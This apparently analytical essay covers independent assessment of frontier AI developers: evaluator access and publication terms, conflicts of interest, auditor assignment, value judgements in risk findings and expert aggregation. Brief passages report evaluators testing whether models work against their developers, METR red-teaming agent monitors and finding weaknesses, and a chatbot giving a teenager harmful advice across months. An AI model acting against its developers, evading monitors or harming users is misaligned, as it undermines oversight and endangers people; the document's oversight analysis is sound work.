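| Who pays? | METR's donors; AI companies provide free use of their models | Apollo generally charges its clients a market price |
| Who sets the agenda? | METR assesses Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Apollo tests four agreed claims about whether models work against their developers |
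| What can they see? | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data and records, and staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Who controls publication? | Anthropic has no veto; it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public | OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
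| What about other ties? | Evaluators must not hold Anthropic shares or take its funding | Apollo recuses staff with a financial interest in the company |

The condition on shares and funding comes from Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, and the point about approving team members comes from Mother Jones.

Critics of OpenAI's terms focused more on access to employees than on access to documents. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in a report carried by Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. Von Arx wanted interviews because employees "help you find your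 blind spots". This seems right, since assessors can use records to answer only the questions they think to ask.

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. A decent argument for this rule is that an employee may be repeating a rumour. And if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. But the rule lets the company under assessment delay or weaken evidence from its own staff, and an employee who knows this has less reason to come forward.

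Employees may have had a stronger reason to keep quiet. OpenAI had fired three safety researchers in October, saying they had broken its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account. Balesni wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak to third parties. If that is true, assessors who depend on interviews will find less, whatever the reason for the firings.

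The other three OpenAI agreements are also narrow. METR will examine misaligned behaviour in one large training run, which OpenAI acknowledged was less than METR had proposed. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, has six weeks to review some of the company's alignment tests and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four is checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, which was the main thing an evaluator with an employee's access could have done.

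OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that it expected to deepen these relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to staff not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for the claims being tested. That may be true, but it does not make the access "employee-like", and the critics are right that OpenAI promised more than it delivered. Mowshowitz still thought the pilots were worth having, since no law had forced OpenAI to run them.

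Anthropic's terms for METR are clearly better, but METR is the only evaluator at the highest of the company's three access levels. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lowest, where evaluators need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, so the outside check on the pathogen question is among the easiest for the company to suppress. Some of what SecureBio learns would be dangerous to publish, but narrow redactions of the kind METR accepts could remove that material. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review.

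The security consultant Jacob Krell made a more practical objection in Global Security Mag: "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the examiners regulators station inside large banks, and Krell pointed out that banks get teams of examiners with decades of practice. METR's six people will have to leave many things unread, so a subject's absence from their findings doesn't mean they checked it and found no problems.

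### When the evidence stays secret

METR's report of 5 November 2026 on the pace of Anthropic's research shows that redactions can withhold important evidence from readers. Under an arrangement separate from the embedded one, METR had about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR wrote that some of the findings "that most informed our conclusions about risk were redacted", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Chan and Huamani of the Associated Press reported that the redactions also limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates.

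Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. He wrote that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk that worried METR.

The roadmap argument is a good one, but the commercial argument protects the company, which was preparing to sell shares to the public that same month. McCandlish offered the two together, so a reader cannot tell which explains a particular redaction. Anthropic could label each redaction with its reason, or let a second group, such as a government panel bound to secrecy, read the full version and say whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions. Either step would still keep the roadmap from competitors.

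METR's experience at Anthropic also bears on whether evaluators soften their criticism to protect their access. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. METR sharply criticised an Anthropic risk report in May, yet Anthropic gave it more access in October. METR's *Updates* page also lists two exercises in 2026, one at each company, in which its staff attacked the systems that monitor AI agents and publicly reported that they had found new weaknesses. So evaluators do not always lose access when they criticise a company. However, METR is unusually well known and well funded, and Anthropic would have attracted bad publicity by dropping it. A smaller evaluator might be more cautious, and outsiders would not know what criticism it had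 left out.

### Do strict rules exclude the people who know most?

The usual objection to strict conflict-of-interest rules is that they exclude the most knowledgeable people. This is a serious problem in AI because the most advanced models exist only inside a few companies, and most of the people who understand them best work there. The EU's rule excludes all of these employees. People who have left may still have a stake. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out that some evaluators will come from AI companies and hold shares they cannot sell for some time. Others may hope for a job at a company they are assessing.

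The best evidence on whether such ties matter comes from drug regulation. In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter compared 15 years of votes on the FDA's drug committees with members' reported financial interests. Members with ties only to the company seeking approval were more likely to vote in its favour than members with no ties. This tendency was strongest among those who served on advisory boards for that company alone. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors were not detectably different from members with no ties.

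This suggests that a blanket ban on industry ties would exclude some people who vote much like everyone else. The study can't prove that money changed anyone's vote, since a company may hire doctors who already like its drug. But this distinction matters little to a panel that wants to avoid biased votes.

The result may not carry over fully to AI. An FDA committee usually judges one company's product, so a doctor who advises several companies has less reason to favour the applicant and may even have a reason to favour its rivals. An AI panel that judges one model is in a similar position. But if the question is whether all frontier developers should slow down, or whether a law should bind them, the rivals want much the same thing, so ties to several of them would be no safer than ties to one. A full-time salary and shares are also a much stronger tie than occasional consulting.

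A panel can often get an insider's knowledge without giving the insider a vote. An engineer from a developer could explain how a training run works, answer questions and leave before the panel deliberates. The panel might then miss a bad assumption that only an insider would think to question. Former employees who have sold their shares could catch some of these assumptions. The case for excluding current employees is strongest when the panel decides its verdict, because technical knowledge matters least at that stage.

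It also matters whether a panel appears independent. The InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies, warns in its *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* that allegations of bias can undermine a report however competent the panel is. Including an employee of an AI company could therefore make people trust a panel's findings less, even if that employee is scrupulously honest and makes the findings more accurate.

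Rules about money don't cover some ties. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, is also co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI, according to the UN's list of members. He has a public position on how dangerous AI is, which is no reason to doubt his honesty. Most people with a long record in the field have one too, including those who think the danger is exaggerated. Excluding them all would leave a panel of novices, so the sensible response to strong opinions is to disclose and balance them.

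### Recusal, pooled funding and assignment by the state

Recusal means that a member with a conflict steps out of the relevant discussion and vote. It works well when the conflict concerns one company, as in Apollo's rule about staff with a financial interest. Four members of the UN panel work for technology companies, and recusal would work if a brief concerned one of their employers. It is much less useful for the panel's annual report, which covers the whole industry, because those four members would have to sit out either nearly all of the work or almost none of it.

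Pooled funding breaks the link between who pays and what an evaluator finds. Several donors or companies pay into one fund, and somebody else decides which evaluators get the money. Koivula and Tlaie worry that many assessors are small enough to depend on the companies they assess. They cite Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its books and ignored signs of fraud. A pool would have made it harder to trade fees for leniency. Pooling offers less protection against interests that all the payers share, because AI companies that pay into a voluntary fund could all agree to keep it small. Setting the contributions by law would reduce that risk.

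METR has shown that an evaluator can operate without any company money. It announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Few evaluators could do the same, and those that did would still depend on donors, who have their own views about AI.

Funders should also be unable to take their money back. Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos, members of the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, argue in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026) that a company must not be able to control an overseer by withdrawing funds or penalising members for decisions it dislikes. They also want the overseer to control its own membership. Both have an obvious interest in presenting their board as a model, but their point about money is sound, because members of a body that has to ask for next year's budget will know which findings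 might put its funding at risk.

California's expert group went further in November 2026, recommending that the state consider assigning auditors itself so that AI companies no longer hire their own, according to CalMatters. The recommendations it reported would also require independent auditors to test AI models, and an auditor could lose its licence for being too little independent, among other reasons. The group's four members were Alondra Nelson; Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who studies the governance of science and technology; Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive; and Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins.

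Other proposals would give evaluators and the state more information about developers. Developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees. The group also wanted developers to prove that they can shut a model down in an emergency, and wanted the state to be able to limit the use of AI to design AI. The report covers only catastrophic risk, not discrimination, job losses or children's mental health.

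Having the state assign auditors is the most direct answer to the soft pressure that Saurous described, because an auditor would no longer need a company to like it. Companies could still pay for audits, and the group seems to expect them to, since it proposed a surcharge on auditors' fees to fund a public computing service. Their payments would matter less if they could not choose the auditor. Assignment would also prevent a company from giving its most sensitive topic to the evaluator with the weakest publication rights.

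It would, however, make auditors dependent on the state. Officials who both assign audits and license auditors can reward or punish an auditor as easily as a company can. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that governments depend on taxes from the companies they regulate, and California is home to some of the largest AI companies. Drawing auditors by lot from a list of qualified ones would limit officials' discretion. That would be difficult at first, because so few evaluators have the necessary skills that METR is working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI.

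Choosing the auditor also does not determine what the auditor may see. Kalkar and colleagues point out that SB 813, the law California passed in September to recognise independent verification organisations, does not require any developer to use one. The state could therefore assign an excellent auditor to a company that had no duty to open its records. Changing that would take a new law, and legislators can begin proposing bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December. Illinois will require annual outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028.

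## How value judgements enter a technical safety finding

Even an auditor with no ties to a developer and full access to its records would have to decide how much evidence is enough to call a model safe. Philosophers of science have argued about this kind of decision since the 1950s. They call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim "inductive risk", and it matters morally when the error would harm someone. If that potential harm should affect how much evidence is enough, a panel's values can affect its findings before anyone asks it whether a risk is acceptable.

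### The argument from inductive risk

The best-known version comes from the American philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. It has five steps:

1. Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
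4. How strong the evidence needs to be depends on how bad, in moral terms, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists make value judgments as part of their job.

Rudner points out that a factory inspector needs strong evidence to accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, because a mistake could kill people, but needs much less when checking a batch of belt buckles for defects. He also wonders how sure the Manhattan Project scientists wanted to be, before they tested the first atomic bomb, that it would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they ever asked themselves the question in those terms.

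Statistical conventions already contain an answer to step 4, though researchers seldom think of it as a moral one. They commonly design a trial to have a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real effect. This makes sense when testing whether a drug works, since a false alarm would put a useless drug on the market. It seems the wrong way round when testing whether an AI model helps novices make a pathogen, because missing a real effect could put a dangerous model into use, while a false alarm would delay a harmless one.

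The philosopher Heather Douglas extends the argument to earlier stages of research in *Inductive risk and values in science* (2000), where she argues that the harm from possible errors should also influence how scientists choose methods, characterise data and interpret results. In one of her cases, summarised in the reading notes *Douglas on choices and values in science*, three groups examined the same slides of liver tissue from rats dosed with dioxin, a toxic chemical. The groups reported different results because they had different standards for what counted as a cancerous lesion. A strict standard misses some real cancers and makes dioxin look safer, while a loose one has the opposite effect.

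The people who grade a pathogen test must decide whether to count a volunteer's nearly correct plan as a success. Counting it makes the model look more dangerous. A panel that sees only the final scores may never learn about this decision, in which case it can't correct for it.

### Two experts who agree on the probability

Simple arithmetic shows how much can depend on step 4. Suppose a company can release a model or withhold it, and let *p* be the probability that releasing it would cause serious harm. Withholding a harmless model causes a loss of 1 unit, releasing a harmful one causes a loss of *L* units, and a correct decision causes no loss.

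Releasing the model then has an expected cost of *p* × *L*, and withholding it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. The company should withhold the model if *pL* is greater than 1 − *p*, which is the same as saying:

*p* > 1 / (1 + *L*)

Withholding is the better choice when the probability of harm exceeds the right-hand side. The table shows the result for three values of *L* when everyone agrees that the probability is 5%.

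| How much worse a wrong release is (*L*) | Bar for withholding | Expected cost of releasing | Expected cost of withholding | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 10% | 0.45 | 0.95 | Release |
| 19 times | 5% | 0.95 | 0.95 | Either |
| 99 times | 1% | 4.95 | 0.95 | Withhold |

Two experts with the same evidence, the same estimate and the same rule for turning an estimate into a decision can still disagree about whether this model is safe enough. An expert who thinks a wrong release is nine times as bad as a wrong delay will call the model safe enough, while one who thinks it is 99 times as bad will call the model unsafe.

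Nobody can measure *L* in a laboratory, because it depends on how many people a disaster might kill, what the world loses while the model sits unused, and whether the company's lost revenue counts as a loss. It also depends on whether harm to people who never agreed to the risk is worse than the same harm to people who did.

More research would bring these two experts to agree only if it moved the estimated probability below 1%, where both would release the model, or above 10%, where both would withhold it. They would still disagree at 3% or 8%. Safeguards can also bring them to agree. If better filters cut the probability to 0.5% without making the model much less useful, both experts could support release without changing their minds about *L*. The developers who released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 took this approach.

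### Could experts just report the probability?

One reply is that the panel should report the 5% and let someone else choose *L*. Richard Jeffrey made this reply to Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He agreed that anyone who accepts hypotheses must make value judgments, but concluded that scientists should therefore assign probabilities to hypotheses instead of accepting them, and leave the decisions to the people who have to act.

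Jeffrey's main reason is that one finding can serve many decisions. Suppose a test gives some probability that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A doctor who wants to inoculate children should demand a higher probability than a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys. If the scientist declares the vaccine safe or unsafe, one of them may get the wrong answer. Applying the strictest standard to everyone doesn't solve the problem, because the vet could lose a vaccine that was good enough for the monkeys. If the scientist reports the probability instead, the doctor and the vet can each apply their own standard.

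The same reasoning applies to AI. One company might rely on a finding about pathogens to offer a model through a website, where it can monitor users and switch the model off. Another might rely on the same finding to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, which anyone could then copy and nobody could recall. A mistake is harder to undo in the second case, so a single verdict of "safe" would serve at least one of the companies badly.

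Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, divided the work in a similar way. According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025), he thought that a technologist's role in a democracy ends with quantifying the risk, and he saw decision-making by experts as a sign of an autocratic society.

Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 5%, and so must also judge whether the evidence for that hypothesis is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that it is not a scientist's job to accept any hypothesis, including one about probabilities. But he considered Rudner's point one of the most serious difficulties for his own view. He also admitted that his view needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities, and that it did not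 resemble ordinary science. Physics textbooks, for example, present Maxwell's equations without giving their probability.

Jeffrey seems right about individual scientists. I can be 80% sure that it will rain without first accepting a claim about how sure I am. But a panel eventually has to stop collecting evidence and publish a figure that other people will treat as settled. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* also uses the difference between private and public decisions to strengthen Rudner's answer, and concludes that science advisers cannot avoid value judgments in practice.

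The format of a panel's report can force a value judgement. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows developers to express a risk as a label such as "moderate" or "critical". If panel members think a risk lies close to the border between two labels, they have to decide whether to round up, which might cause a needless delay, or round down, which might leave people exposed.

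### Hedged findings

The philosopher Gregor Betz defends value-free advice without relying on probabilities. *To Hedge or Not to Hedge* describes his strategy of weakening a claim until hardly anyone could doubt it. Scientists can add a condition, give several readings of ambiguous data or state a range. For example, they could say that vaccines reduce the risk of asymptomatic COVID-19 infection, assuming that asymptomatic infections respond to vaccines in the same way as symptomatic ones. Betz thinks that careful hedging can make even a contentious claim about as certain as the claim that coal burns. The chance of error would then be too small to matter in any decision, so step 4 of Rudner's argument would no longer apply. He models his approach on how the UN's climate panel reports uncertainty.

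A panel could hedge its finding about pathogens by writing, "If real attackers would struggle at the same steps as the volunteers, and nobody gets around the safeguards, this model adds little risk." Members with very different values could all sign that sentence. But the company would still have to decide whether to rely on the two conditions, and it may know less about them than the panel does. Betz could fairly reply that the company should make that judgement, since it answers for the decision, but a panel can hedge so heavily that its advice no longer helps anyone decide.

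*To Hedge or Not to Hedge* offers a different defence, based on what a government may fairly use to justify its policies to the public. On this view, scientists should hedge when a claim depends on standards of evaluation that are not widely shared. This rule is more useful to panels than hedging everything. A panel can report without qualification how many volunteers completed a task, because almost everyone would count them the same way. It should be more careful about calling a model "safe", because people reasonably disagree about what a model must do to deserve the word.

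### When the probability is itself a guess

The example of the two experts assumed that they had a good estimate of the probability. In AI, experts rarely have one, even setting aside their disagreements about what it should be. Ziosi and colleagues reviewed unsolved problems in managing the risks of advanced AI and found little research quantifying those risks. Catastrophes such as losing control of a model have no useful historical record, and harms such as discrimination are hard to express as a number.

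Other experts share these doubts. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement). On average, the experts agreed (+1.23) that a lack of reliable methods for estimating risk makes thresholds hard to set and apply. They were neutral on average (0.00) about whether poor estimates are a reason against automatically banning deployment when a system exceeds a risk threshold.

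Jeffrey's division of labour is less attractive under these conditions, because the panel has no trustworthy figure to hand over. It could instead give a range, such as a 2% to 20% probability of serious harm. A decision-maker whose threshold for withholding the model is 1% should withhold it, since the whole range is above that threshold. If the threshold is 10%, the range doesn't settle the decision. The panel therefore can't know whether its range is enough to decide on without knowing something about the decision-maker's values.

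Another option is to ignore probabilities and choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Jeffrey called this rule, known as minimax, "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism". It would block the release of every model for which *L* is greater than 1, whatever the tests had shown. Jeffrey conceded that people sometimes do well to be this cautious, but said that nobody had explained when, and advocates of great caution about AI still need that explanation.

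Most of Rudner's argument applies to AI. Step 2 is even more convincing than for drugs and belt buckles, because testers can fail to bring out an ability that a model has, and users may combine the model with tools that didn't exist when it was tested. Step 4 also holds for any verdict that a model is safe enough. Step 1 is the weak point, because a panel doesn't have to accept or reject the claim that a model is safe. It can give a range, state its assumptions and leave the verdict to the decision-maker. But this removes only the last value judgment. The testers will already have decided how hard to test the model and how to grade borderline answers, and those decisions affect both ends of the range. In an earlier study of dioxin, *The Use of Science in Policy-Making*, Douglas similarly concluded that nobody can claim risk assessment is free of values.

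The value-free ideal can still be useful. Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, restates it as the goal that scientists should avoid significant value judgments in their scientific choices as far as possible. A panel can pursue that goal and still admit where it fell short. Rudner asked for something similar when he wrote that objectivity lies partly in being precise about which value judgments an inquiry contains. An AI panel would do this by publishing its grading rules and saying how the result would change under stricter or looser ones.

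### Which harms a panel tests for

Rudner did not base his claim that values enter science on scientists' choice of which problems to study, since his opponents could answer that such choices come before the science starts. The distinction between choosing a problem and studying it matters much less to a panel's readers, because someone who hears that a model has passed its safety tests will probably assume that the tests covered the important dangers.

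*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded the policies in which 12 developers describe how they manage catastrophic risks. Nine of the 12 monitor between two and four kinds of risk, such as weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Most give no reason for leaving others out. Cohere, however, said it excluded nuclear risks and self-replicating AI because studies of whether such abilities would arise and cause harm were methodologically immature. That is a reasonable scientific complaint, but it doesn't show that the risks are small. Excluding a risk because nobody can measure it yet involves a value judgement that missing a real danger is a less serious mistake than monitoring for one that never arises.

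Emotional dependence on chatbots shows how the criteria for selecting risks can exclude a harm. OpenAI and Meta list criteria for including a risk in their frameworks, such as that it should be measurable and that its harm should be instantaneous or irremediable. When a user gradually stops seeing friends and talks to a chatbot instead, the harm is slow, hard to measure and perhaps reversible, so it could fail to qualify even if it affected millions of people.

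The usual tests would also tend to miss it. Ziosi and colleagues point out that developers often test models in short exchanges, while some of the most severe harms build up gradually. They cite the case of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, in which the model gave harmful advice and mentioned suicide 1,275 times across many separate chats. A test that scored each reply separately could miss harm that built up over months.

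### How a panel defines harm

Before a panel can measure political bias in a chatbot, it has to say what an unbiased chatbot would do. Such a chatbot might be equally willing to help with equivalent requests from the left and the right. It might follow the best evidence, even where this embarrasses one side more than the other. Or its answers might reflect the spread of public opinion.

Definitions of political bias can conflict. Suppose a chatbot corrects every false claim it meets, and one party's politicians happen to make more of them. A panel that defines bias as departure from the evidence would rate the chatbot well, but a panel that defines it as unequal treatment could find the chatbot biased from the same transcripts, because it corrects one side more often. More tests would make both results more precise, but the panel would still have to choose a definition.

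A broad definition of harm can contain a value judgement in a single word. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) includes "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms" among the severe harms that AI developers should prevent. There is good reason to look beyond weapons and cyberattacks, and this definition covers slow changes that many company frameworks omit. But people disagree about which changes in social norms are unwelcome, so a panel that applied the definition would have to take a side, or at least say whose view it was using.

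### Whose harm counts

A panel also has to add up harms to different people. Khlaaf and Myers West describe two ways of doing this that Starr distinguished. In what Starr called an individual value system, each further day of a person's disability counts as worse than the one before, so one person disabled for a year is worse than 365 people disabled for a day each. If a panel totals the days instead, the two outcomes are equally bad.

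Language models raise this problem because, as Ziosi and colleagues report, they tend to be less safe in languages with little training text. Suppose 98% of a chatbot's users write in English and get a dangerous answer in 0.1% of conversations, while the other 2% write in a smaller language and get one in 3% of conversations. The average across all users is about 0.16%. The chatbot passes if the panel applies a limit of 0.5% to that average, but fails if the panel applies the same limit to each group, because the smaller group's rate is six times the limit.

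Both methods are mathematically sound. Someone who wants to prevent as many dangerous answers as possible would prefer the average, while someone who thinks a minority should not bear most of the risk would prefer the group limit. Panels could report both figures with almost no extra work if the developer has tested the model in the smaller language.

### Who sets AI risk thresholds today

In some older industries, public authorities set explicit limits on risk. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of American aviation, where the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In Britain's nuclear industry, the annual risk of death per plant is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. These limits imply judgments about how much safety is worth, but anyone can read them and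 argue for different limits.

AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company promises to add safeguards or stop. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler and colleagues, 2024) explains that these are easier to evaluate reliably than thresholds stated as risks, though less principled. The paper recommends that companies first decide how much risk would be too much, use that limit to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds. It describes regulators as the most legitimate bodies to define the limits on risk.

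Using a capability threshold is sensible if the company first sets out how much risk it will accept. If it goes straight to the threshold, it has still made that decision, but nobody outside can see what it decided. Ziosi and colleagues add that a capability threshold often leaves out circumstances that affect the danger, such as how many attackers there are and what else they can use.

Stelling and colleagues found that companies mostly leave out this step, at least in public. None of the 12 companies documented a process for deciding how much risk to tolerate. All scored 0% on seeking outside guidance or public input about that decision, except Google DeepMind, which scored 10% for mentioning relevant research and information from industry forums. No company stated what probability of severe harm it would accept.

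Several companies defined severe harm, but with very different thresholds. For OpenAI, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's threshold is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. An attack that killed 500 people would be well above xAI's threshold and probably below OpenAI's. Neither threshold is a scientific error, and the public had no documented part in choosing either.

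The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that thresholds set "clear boundaries for acceptable levels of risk". But Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift is meaningful.

The grading has limits. Stelling and colleagues assessed only what companies had written down, so a company that consults people privately would get no credit. They took their criteria from industries with decades of practice and intended them to be demanding. They also graded an Anthropic policy that the company replaced in February 2026. Even so, the near absence of consultation is hard to excuse as inexperience, because asking people for input doesn't require any new science. Companies had also pledged to do something similar. At a summit in Seoul in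 May 2024, 16 of them promised to define thresholds for intolerable risk, and according to Raman and colleagues, the pledge stressed input from a range of trusted actors.

Some companies also tie their thresholds to what their competitors do. Stelling and colleagues describe clauses at OpenAI and Anthropic that let each company consider rivals' practices when it judges its own safeguards. Under the Anthropic policy they graded, the company might lower its own requirements if another developer released a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that it would be adding little to the total risk. This argument is coherent for one company, but if every company adopts it, each can truthfully say that it has added only a little while the total keeps rising. Ziosi and colleagues also describe this danger.

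Ziosi and colleagues found no settled method for combining different risks into one decision. A model might slightly increase the chance of a cyberattack, discriminate against some job applicants and speed up medical research. These effects have no common unit, and it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. Experts surveyed for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) expected thresholds to work better for weapons than for bias or effects on democracy. Several also doubted that companies facing competition would stop development after crossing a threshold.

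Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over decisions about acceptable risk that belong to democratic institutions. Their main concern is military AI, and they are harsher about the motives of people in AI safety than their evidence justifies. But the grading supports them on the narrower question of who currently chooses the thresholds in company frameworks.

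The experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed wanted neither companies nor governments to choose alone. The table gives their average scores on the same scale from −2 to +2.

| Who should set thresholds? | Average score |
|---|---|
| Panels of stakeholders | +1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
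| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

Schuett and colleagues invited 379 people to take the survey, mostly from a network of experts that advises the OECD, and fewer than 130 answered this question. About three-fifths of those who gave a country lived in the United States, Britain or France. Still, the gap between the top and bottom entries in the table is large enough that a somewhat different sample would probably have ranked those entries in the same order.

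The survey's stakeholder panels would include governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people whom the risks affect, so the result is not evidence of support for panels appointed only for their expertise. When Schuett and colleagues asked who should provide input, academic and research institutions scored +1.43, the people most affected by the risks +1.04 and the general public +0.66. Some respondents worried that the public knows too little about the technology to contribute much. That is a good reason to leave the estimate of *p* to specialists, but a weaker reason to leave them the choice of *L*, because people can say how bad a harm would be for them without knowing how a model works, provided someone explains what the harm would involve.

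## How a panel combines opinions and reports disagreement

Even if someone outside the panel chooses *L*, the members still have to estimate *p*, and they will rarely all agree on a figure. They can negotiate a text that everyone accepts, take a vote, or write down their estimates privately and average them. The same opinions can produce quite different findings depending on the method.

### Drafting, voting and private estimates

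In consensus drafting, a few members write a text, the others comment, and the drafters revise it until nobody objects strongly enough to hold it up. Diplomats like the result because it gives them a shared starting point. The United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025) calls expert consensus a critical component of cooperation on new technologies. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) says the panel reached a "broad consensus" in the three months after its first meeting, through a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online.

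The easiest way to end an argument over a draft is to make the disputed sentence vaguer. Someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 10% can both sign a statement that AI "could" cause one. Drafting also favours whoever writes first, because people mostly comment on the text they are given and seldom notice what is missing. It favours stubborn members too, especially near a deadline.

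Voting needs a question with fixed answers, which members discuss before they vote. The FDA's regular committees and the EU's AI panel both take votes. One holdout can't block a vote, and readers learn how large the minority was. But a member who is 51% sure counts the same as one who is 99% sure. Members who vote in turn may also follow those who went first, so in 2008 the FDA told its committees to vote simultaneously. A vote on a question such as "Is this model safe enough?" also doesn't show why members voted as they did, since two members with the same estimate of the risk may fear different errors.

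Structured elicitation tries to keep the benefits of discussion without the social pressure. The best-known version is Delphi, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s:

1. A facilitator sends every expert the same question, and each answers privately, with reasons.
2. The facilitator circulates the answers and reasons without names.
3. Each expert privately revises their answer or explains why they are keeping it.
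4. The facilitator repeats this for a set number of rounds, or until the answers stop moving, and reports the middle and the spread.

Experts in a Delphi study can see the middle of the group's answers, and some will move towards it because they are uncomfortable being outliers. The answers then converge even though nobody has learned anything. Because the experts comment in writing, they are also slow to discover when two of them have read the question differently.

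The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a newer method from Australian researchers, deals with the second problem by letting experts talk. Members first study the evidence and privately write down their lowest and highest plausible values and their best estimate. They then see everyone's figures and discuss the differences with a facilitator. Afterwards each member makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator averages these, so members don't have to agree. A confident speaker can still sway the discussion, but a member who is too polite to contradict a famous colleague aloud can do so in the private estimate.

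Both methods take time and depend heavily on the facilitator, who words the question. Neither can supply missing evidence. If all the members rely on the same weak test of a model, averaging their estimates won't remove the test's flaws. IDEA still looks like the best of these methods for estimating a risk, because it records what members think before and after they hear each other. Drafting is better suited to explaining the estimate, once the numbers are on record and nobody can make them vaguer.

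### Nine members and three averages

Suppose a panel of nine has followed the IDEA steps. In their final estimates, five members put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and four put it at 10%. The facilitator could report any of three averages.

The median is the fifth-largest of the nine estimates, 0.1%. The mean is their sum, 40.5%, divided by nine, or 4.5%. For the geometric mean, the facilitator multiplies the nine estimates together and takes the ninth root, which is equivalent to averaging their powers of ten. Since 0.1% is 10⁻³ and 10% is 10⁻¹, the average power is (5 × −3 + 4 × −1) / 9, or about −2.11, which gives roughly 0.8%.

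Now replace one member of the first camp with one from the second.

| Average | Five at 0.1%, four at 10% | Four at 0.1%, five at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.1% | 10% |
| Mean | 4.5% | 5.6% |
| Geometric mean | 0.8% | 1.3% |

One appointment has raised the median a hundredfold. An official who knew the candidates' views could determine the finding by choosing the ninth member.

The choice of average can also determine whether a company releases a model. With the original nine members, a company whose threshold for withholding is 1% would release the model if the panel reported the median or the geometric mean, but withhold it if the panel reported the arithmetic mean.

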